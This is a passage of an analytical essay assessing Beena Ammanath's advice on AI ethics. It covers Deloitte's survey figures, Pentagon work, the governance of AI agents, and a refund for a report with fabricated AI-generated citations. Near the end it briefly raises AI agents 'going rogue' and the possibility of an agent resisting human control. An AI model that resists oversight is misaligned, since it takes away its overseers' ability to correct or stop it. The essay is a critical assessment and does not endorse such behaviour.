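The vacuum cleaner example best supports Ammanath's approach, since a designer who grew up in South Asia might have thought of people sleeping on the floor. But the designer would also need enough influence to delay the product. If the data scientists remain homogeneous and make the main decisions, the people around them can point out a problem and still be overruled. Ammanath's plan is quicker than waiting for more women to become data scientists, but companies would probably need more women in those jobs too.

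### Whether the advice reaches the Pentagon

When discussing Deloitte's Pentagon contract, Ammanath first said that she advises the firm's teams, not its clients. This didn't satisfy Kaye, who asked, "What's the real impact?" Ammanath replied that the team was "offering scenarios that could go wrong". She said there was no "single playbook", and that even she found it hard to be prescriptive because so much depended on the project. She described her part as starting the conversation and "weaving in as much as you can".

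This answer is candid, but it describes conversations, and Kaye had asked about results. Ammanath may have been unable to discuss a defence client's projects, but she didn't claim that she could stop a project or that anyone told her what a client had decided. She also described teams coming to her for advice, and a team that saw no problem would have less reason to come.

According to FedScoop's *How the DOD is developing its AI ethics guidance*, published in 2020, the Defense Department had adopted ethical principles for AI six months earlier. Its Joint AI Center was turning them into guidance for everyone from contracting officers to software developers. A Deloitte team could therefore raise AI ethics with a client that had officially committed to it.

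That may have become harder. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a six-page AI strategy with seven "pace-setting projects". The news site Defense One covered it under the headline *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy*. If the Pentagon no longer asks about ethics, its contractors' own attention to ethics matters more.

Contractors also have less control over how their work is used than Ammanath's team had over the engine data. Her team could see what the data showed about the pilots and refuse to share those findings. A company that builds a development platform for the Pentagon may have no control over what the Pentagon later builds with it, so the company would have to set any limits in the contract or the design before handing over the platform.

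## Survey figures and her remarks since 2023

Since 2023 Ammanath has argued less from her own career and more from Deloitte's surveys of executives. In her ZDNET interview with Gewirtz, she supported much of her advice with percentages. Most of these come from a much smaller survey than the large Deloitte study of ethics in technology that Gewirtz mentions in the introduction, though readers may assume that the study is their source.

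### Four figures from ZDNET

In January 2024, an outside research company surveyed 100 senior US executives online for Deloitte. Deloitte's announcement of the results, *Importance of ethical AI guidelines and policies corresponds with revenue growth* (2024), contains only three of Ammanath's four main figures. She attributed the fourth, 84%, to the "C-level executives surveyed", so it probably comes from the same survey.

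| Figure | What the executives reported | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | Their organisation uses AI | How much it uses AI, or for what |
| About 45% | Their organisation is training staff to work with AI | Whether the training covers ethics |
| 52% | The board is always involved in making policy on the ethical use of AI | Whether the board checks that anyone follows the policy |
| 47% | Ethical guidelines are crucial for brand reputation and trust in the market | Whether guidelines have improved any company's reputation |

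With 100 respondents, chance alone could make a figure near 50% wrong by about ten percentage points in either direction. That assumes the research company chose the executives at random, but the announcement doesn't say how it chose them.

The announcement's title also overstates the survey's findings. In the survey, 55% of the executives linked the importance of ethical guidelines to revenue growth. That is their opinion, and Deloitte reported no comparison of revenue between companies with and without guidelines.

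Ammanath sometimes went further than the survey could support. When Gewirtz asked how a company can apply ethical principles consistently across global teams, she answered that executives had ranked clear guidelines as the most effective way to communicate AI ethics, and that discussions among board members "would ensure consistent, organization-wide policies and actions". But the executives all worked for companies in the United States, and nobody tested what their employees had understood. Board discussions also can't ensure consistent actions, because an overseas office can ignore a policy the board has approved.

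### What executives know

Executives are a reasonable source for what their companies have published, bought or planned, but they may not know whether their companies' AI systems behave better as a result. To find out, researchers would have to examine the systems themselves, for example by comparing the systems' errors before and after a company adopted guidelines.

An earlier Deloitte survey gives reason for caution. *Many Executives Uncertain if Their Organizations Have Ethical Standards for Generative AI* (2023) reports that 56% of respondents didn't know or weren't sure whether their organisation had such standards. The survey, which is the large study Gewirtz mentioned, covered more than 1,700 business and technical professionals, according to BigDATAwire's *New Deloitte Report Emphasizes the Gap* (2023).

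Three months later, 49% of the 100 executives said they had guidelines or policies on the ethical use of AI, and another 37% said theirs were nearly ready. The two surveys covered different people and different questions, so both results may be right. Executives may know about policies their staff have never heard of. That would support Ammanath's earlier advice to train everyone, but it would also mean that we can't tell much about how people work from whether a policy exists.

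Deloitte (2024) surveyed another 100 US executives that June, and 89% said their ethical governance supported innovation. According to CDO Magazine's *82% Executives Expect AI to Boost Employee Retention*, 77% also said their workers were equipped to make ethical decisions about AI independently, but only 24% allowed them to.

This gap matters for Ammanath's view that every employee has a part in AI ethics. In illuminem's *89% of C-Level leaders believe ethical AI governance enhances innovation*, a summary of the same survey, she says governance should "hold both leaders and employees accountable". Employees who can't refuse to use a system can still report its faults, but it would be unfair to hold them responsible for the decision to use it.

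### Generative AI

In her 2024 comments on generative AI, Ammanath was optimistic but called for more rules. In Deloitte's annual survey that year, 46% of respondents said AI would do more social good than other new technologies, up from 33% in 2022. Compliance Week's *Deloitte survey* also reports that 54% saw AI as the most serious ethical risk, down from 57% in 2023 but up from 41% in 2022.

In Deloitte's *Concerns around ethical risks of generative AI remain high amid increased adoption*, Ammanath suggested that people had become more optimistic because they were more familiar with generative AI. This is plausible, but the survey didn't test it. She also said their continued caution showed a need for "specific, evolved ethical frameworks". The survey alone doesn't establish that need, because people can worry too much or too little about a technology. Evidence of harm that existing rules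 had failed to prevent would be a stronger reason for better rules.

Ammanath told Compliance Week, "There's a demand from employees who want to learn more." The publication reported that more employees were receiving AI training but that their follow-up questions were going unanswered. A company could respond by giving staff someone to ask after the course ends.

In August 2024 she appeared on B The Way Forward, a podcast from AnitaB.org, whose board she sits on. The episode's page, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence with Deloitte AI Institute's Beena Ammanath* (2024), quotes her arguing that AI products need teams of people who differ in culture, age, education and place of origin, because diversity would "make your product better and make more profit". She also advised companies to "start with the largest demographic".

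That last piece of advice is hard to reconcile with her story about robotic vacuum cleaners. If most of a company's customers slept in beds, starting with the largest group would lead its designers to overlook people who slept on the floor. A diverse team might still notice them, but the company would need to listen before releasing the product.

RSA Conference, which runs large cybersecurity events, also has a speaker biography for her, but it gives no title, date or summary of a talk.

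### AI agents

Ammanath discussed AI agents at length on 4 February 2026, in an episode of Box's *AI-First Podcast*. Agents are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little human direction. The host, Jon Herstein, was a friendly interviewer and is an executive at Box, a software company that sells AI features.

She mainly argued that AI should be "human-led and AI powered", because developers can't test a model in every situation where people will use it. Doctors, for instance, shouldn't fully trust an agent unless it is completely reliable and transparent, she said. Herstein asked whether people expect that of their doctors. Ammanath said they don't, but that a mistake by an AI system could affect millions of people, and someone would have to correct millions of errors.

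This is a good argument for a higher standard. Suppose doctors misread 2% of scans and an AI system misreads 1%. Different doctors make different mistakes, so a second opinion will catch many of them. But the system may make the same mistake with every patient of a certain kind, and running it again won't help.

Complete reliability is too strict a test. A hospital that insisted on it would reject a system that halved mistakes, even if doctors checked the results. When Ammanath discussed facial recognition with Kaye, she was willing to consider an imperfect system that did better than people. The same reasoning could apply in medicine, provided doctors could still find and correct the system's errors.

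Ammanath wants companies to govern AI agents through technology, process and literacy. Her example of a technical guardrail was a set of AI versions of the people who wrote Deloitte's latest report. They answer questions only about the report, and if someone asks about the weather, they reply that they don't know. Her advice on process and literacy had changed little since her earlier interviews.

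Agents make AI decisions harder to explain. In Ammanath's medical example, one agent reads an image, another checks for drug interactions and a third considers the patient's existing conditions. A company seeking approval from the US Food and Drug Administration would have to show what each agent contributed to the diagnosis.

Responsibility is also harder to settle. Ammanath asked who is responsible if a supplier changes the model inside a product and something goes wrong: the supplier, the company using the product, or the executive who approved the purchase. "It just gets complicated," she said. In 2021 she told companies to decide this before a launch. With agents, companies have a reason to revisit the decision whenever the supplier changes the model, and she now advises putting such matters in the contract.

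Her advice to managers is less convincing. She suggested they start with the processes they use for staff, such as training and performance reviews, and adapt them to agents. Yet she had just objected to comparing AI with a growing child because a child can't do damage on the same scale, and that objection applies to employees too. A performance review may come months after a mistake, and by then an agent could have repeated it thousands of times.

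The Institute's own recommendations are more practical here. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), which names Ammanath as one of four authors, advises companies to decide which actions need human approval, monitor agents as they work and record what the agents do.

### Is governance falling behind?

The Institute surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025. It found that 23% of companies were using AI agents at least moderately and that 74% expected to do so within two years. Only 21% said they had a mature system for governing agents. The Institute concluded that agents were "scaling faster than the guardrails".

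That may be true, but the 74% is a two-year forecast for use, and the current figures for use and governance, 23% and 21%, are close. Those two figures may describe different companies, though, and the report doesn't show how many heavy users of agents had mature governance. It also has no forecast for governance, which could improve over the same two years.

Deloitte's press release says that 21% "of those companies" planning to use agents have mature governance, but the report gives the figure as 21% of all companies surveyed. Respondents rated the maturity of their own companies' governance.

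The survey probably overstates the use of agents in business generally, since every company in it already used AI daily. Deloitte's *Agentic commerce* cites another of the firm's studies, in which only 11% of organisations had agents in production, meaning regular use rather than trials.

A newer survey, for Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), gives better evidence of a problem. Deloitte questioned 501 US leaders between April and June 2026, all at organisations that were at least trying out agents. When asked about obstacles, 70% said they didn't feel they could trust and govern agents. Only 39% considered their organisation prepared or highly prepared in risk, security and governance. The announcement doesn't quote Ammanath.

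She sees boards becoming less cautious. She told Box that directors used to ask her mainly about risk and governance, but over the previous year had asked more about what their competitors were doing. *Agentic commerce* encourages this concern about competitors by calling falling behind "a potentially greater risk" than the dangers it lists. It then uses the low figure for mature governance to urge companies to prepare, though the same figure could equally be a reason for most of them to wait.

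### Getting workers to use AI

Ammanath's best new example comes from a manufacturing company, where her team built a model that warned factory workers when a machine was likely to overheat and fail within five hours. She described it as "99.99% accurate", but the workers trusted their instincts and ignored it. The company then gave them points for using the model, which they could exchange for hats and other company goods, and more of them started using it.

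The accuracy figure, which she may have meant loosely, doesn't show that the workers were wrong. If a machine fails in one of every 10,000 five-hour periods, a system that never gives a warning is right 99.99% of the time. The workers needed to know how many failures the model caught and how many of its warnings were false.

Awarding points for use could also have encouraged people to follow bad warnings. In *Human values in the loop*, Ammanath and her co-authors wanted people to know when to rely on a system and when to override it. Awarding points for correct responses, including reporting a false warning, would have suited that aim better.

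She also told Herstein that the best technology is so easy to use that people "should not even know there's AI under the hood". This is reasonable design advice for a tool that summarises documents. But in her 2021 article on chatbots, she worried that patients wouldn't know whether a machine was advising them, and a company that followed the newer advice everywhere would make that problem worse.

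### Jobs and regulation

Ammanath sounds more confident about jobs when speaking to Herstein than in the report she co-wrote. She said of AI replacing workers, "I haven't even heard that conversation anymore." She said that people now understand what AI can't do and that there is still plenty of work, though of a different kind.

In the report, published a month earlier, 36% of companies expected to fully automate at least a tenth of their jobs within a year, and 82% within three years. Companies were starting with entry-level work such as data entry and basic customer support, and some leaders worried that employees would lose the first step of a career.

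These forecasts show that employers are still discussing replacing workers, but they don't prove that total employment will fall, because new jobs may replace the old ones. Ammanath advised executives to ask of each position, "does this role even make sense?" If they decide it doesn't, the person in that role may not get one of the new jobs.

She said little about regulation in the interview, apart from her remark about medical approval. She compared AI with early cars, which people drove before there were speed limits or seat belts. She said companies can't wait for every safeguard because they are already getting value from AI, so they should keep updating their controls as new risks appear. The comparison also supports stricter rules than she suggested, because early cars killed pedestrians who gained nothing from them, and governments had to set speed limits.

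### Loss of human control

The ZDNET interview, the Box transcript and the 2026 report don't discuss AI that people can no longer stop or that causes a catastrophe. Ammanath told Herstein that managers should make sure agents aren't "going rogue" or "slacking off", but she was talking about agents that perform badly at work. She also said her training as a computer scientist hadn't taught her to consider how code could affect humanity, but she didn't give an extreme example.

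The report tells companies to define where humans should remain in control. It treats this as company governance and doesn't cover what would happen if an agent resisted that control. Neither interviewer asked Ammanath about extreme risks, so her silence isn't evidence that she dismisses them.

### The Australian refund

In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte Australia would partly refund the Australian government for a report containing apparent AI-generated errors. The A$440,000 report reviewed a system for penalising welfare recipients. It cited academic work that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used generative AI.

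Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee and said it had resolved the matter directly with the client. Deloitte didn't answer when the news agency asked whether AI had caused the errors. The government department said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

There is no evidence that Ammanath had any part in the report, and Deloitte's national firms are legally separate. She and Herstein didn't discuss the refund when they spoke four months later, although she said that AI still "hallucinates", or makes things up.

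The case still bears on her advice, because Deloitte already had a framework for trustworthy AI. She had also told ZDNET that the firm introduced training in technology ethics in 2023. It isn't clear whether the Australian team had taken the training, and one bad report can't show that it doesn't work. But an executive could truthfully have said in a survey that Deloitte had a policy and a training programme, when what the government needed was for someone to check the sources in the footnotes before the report went out.
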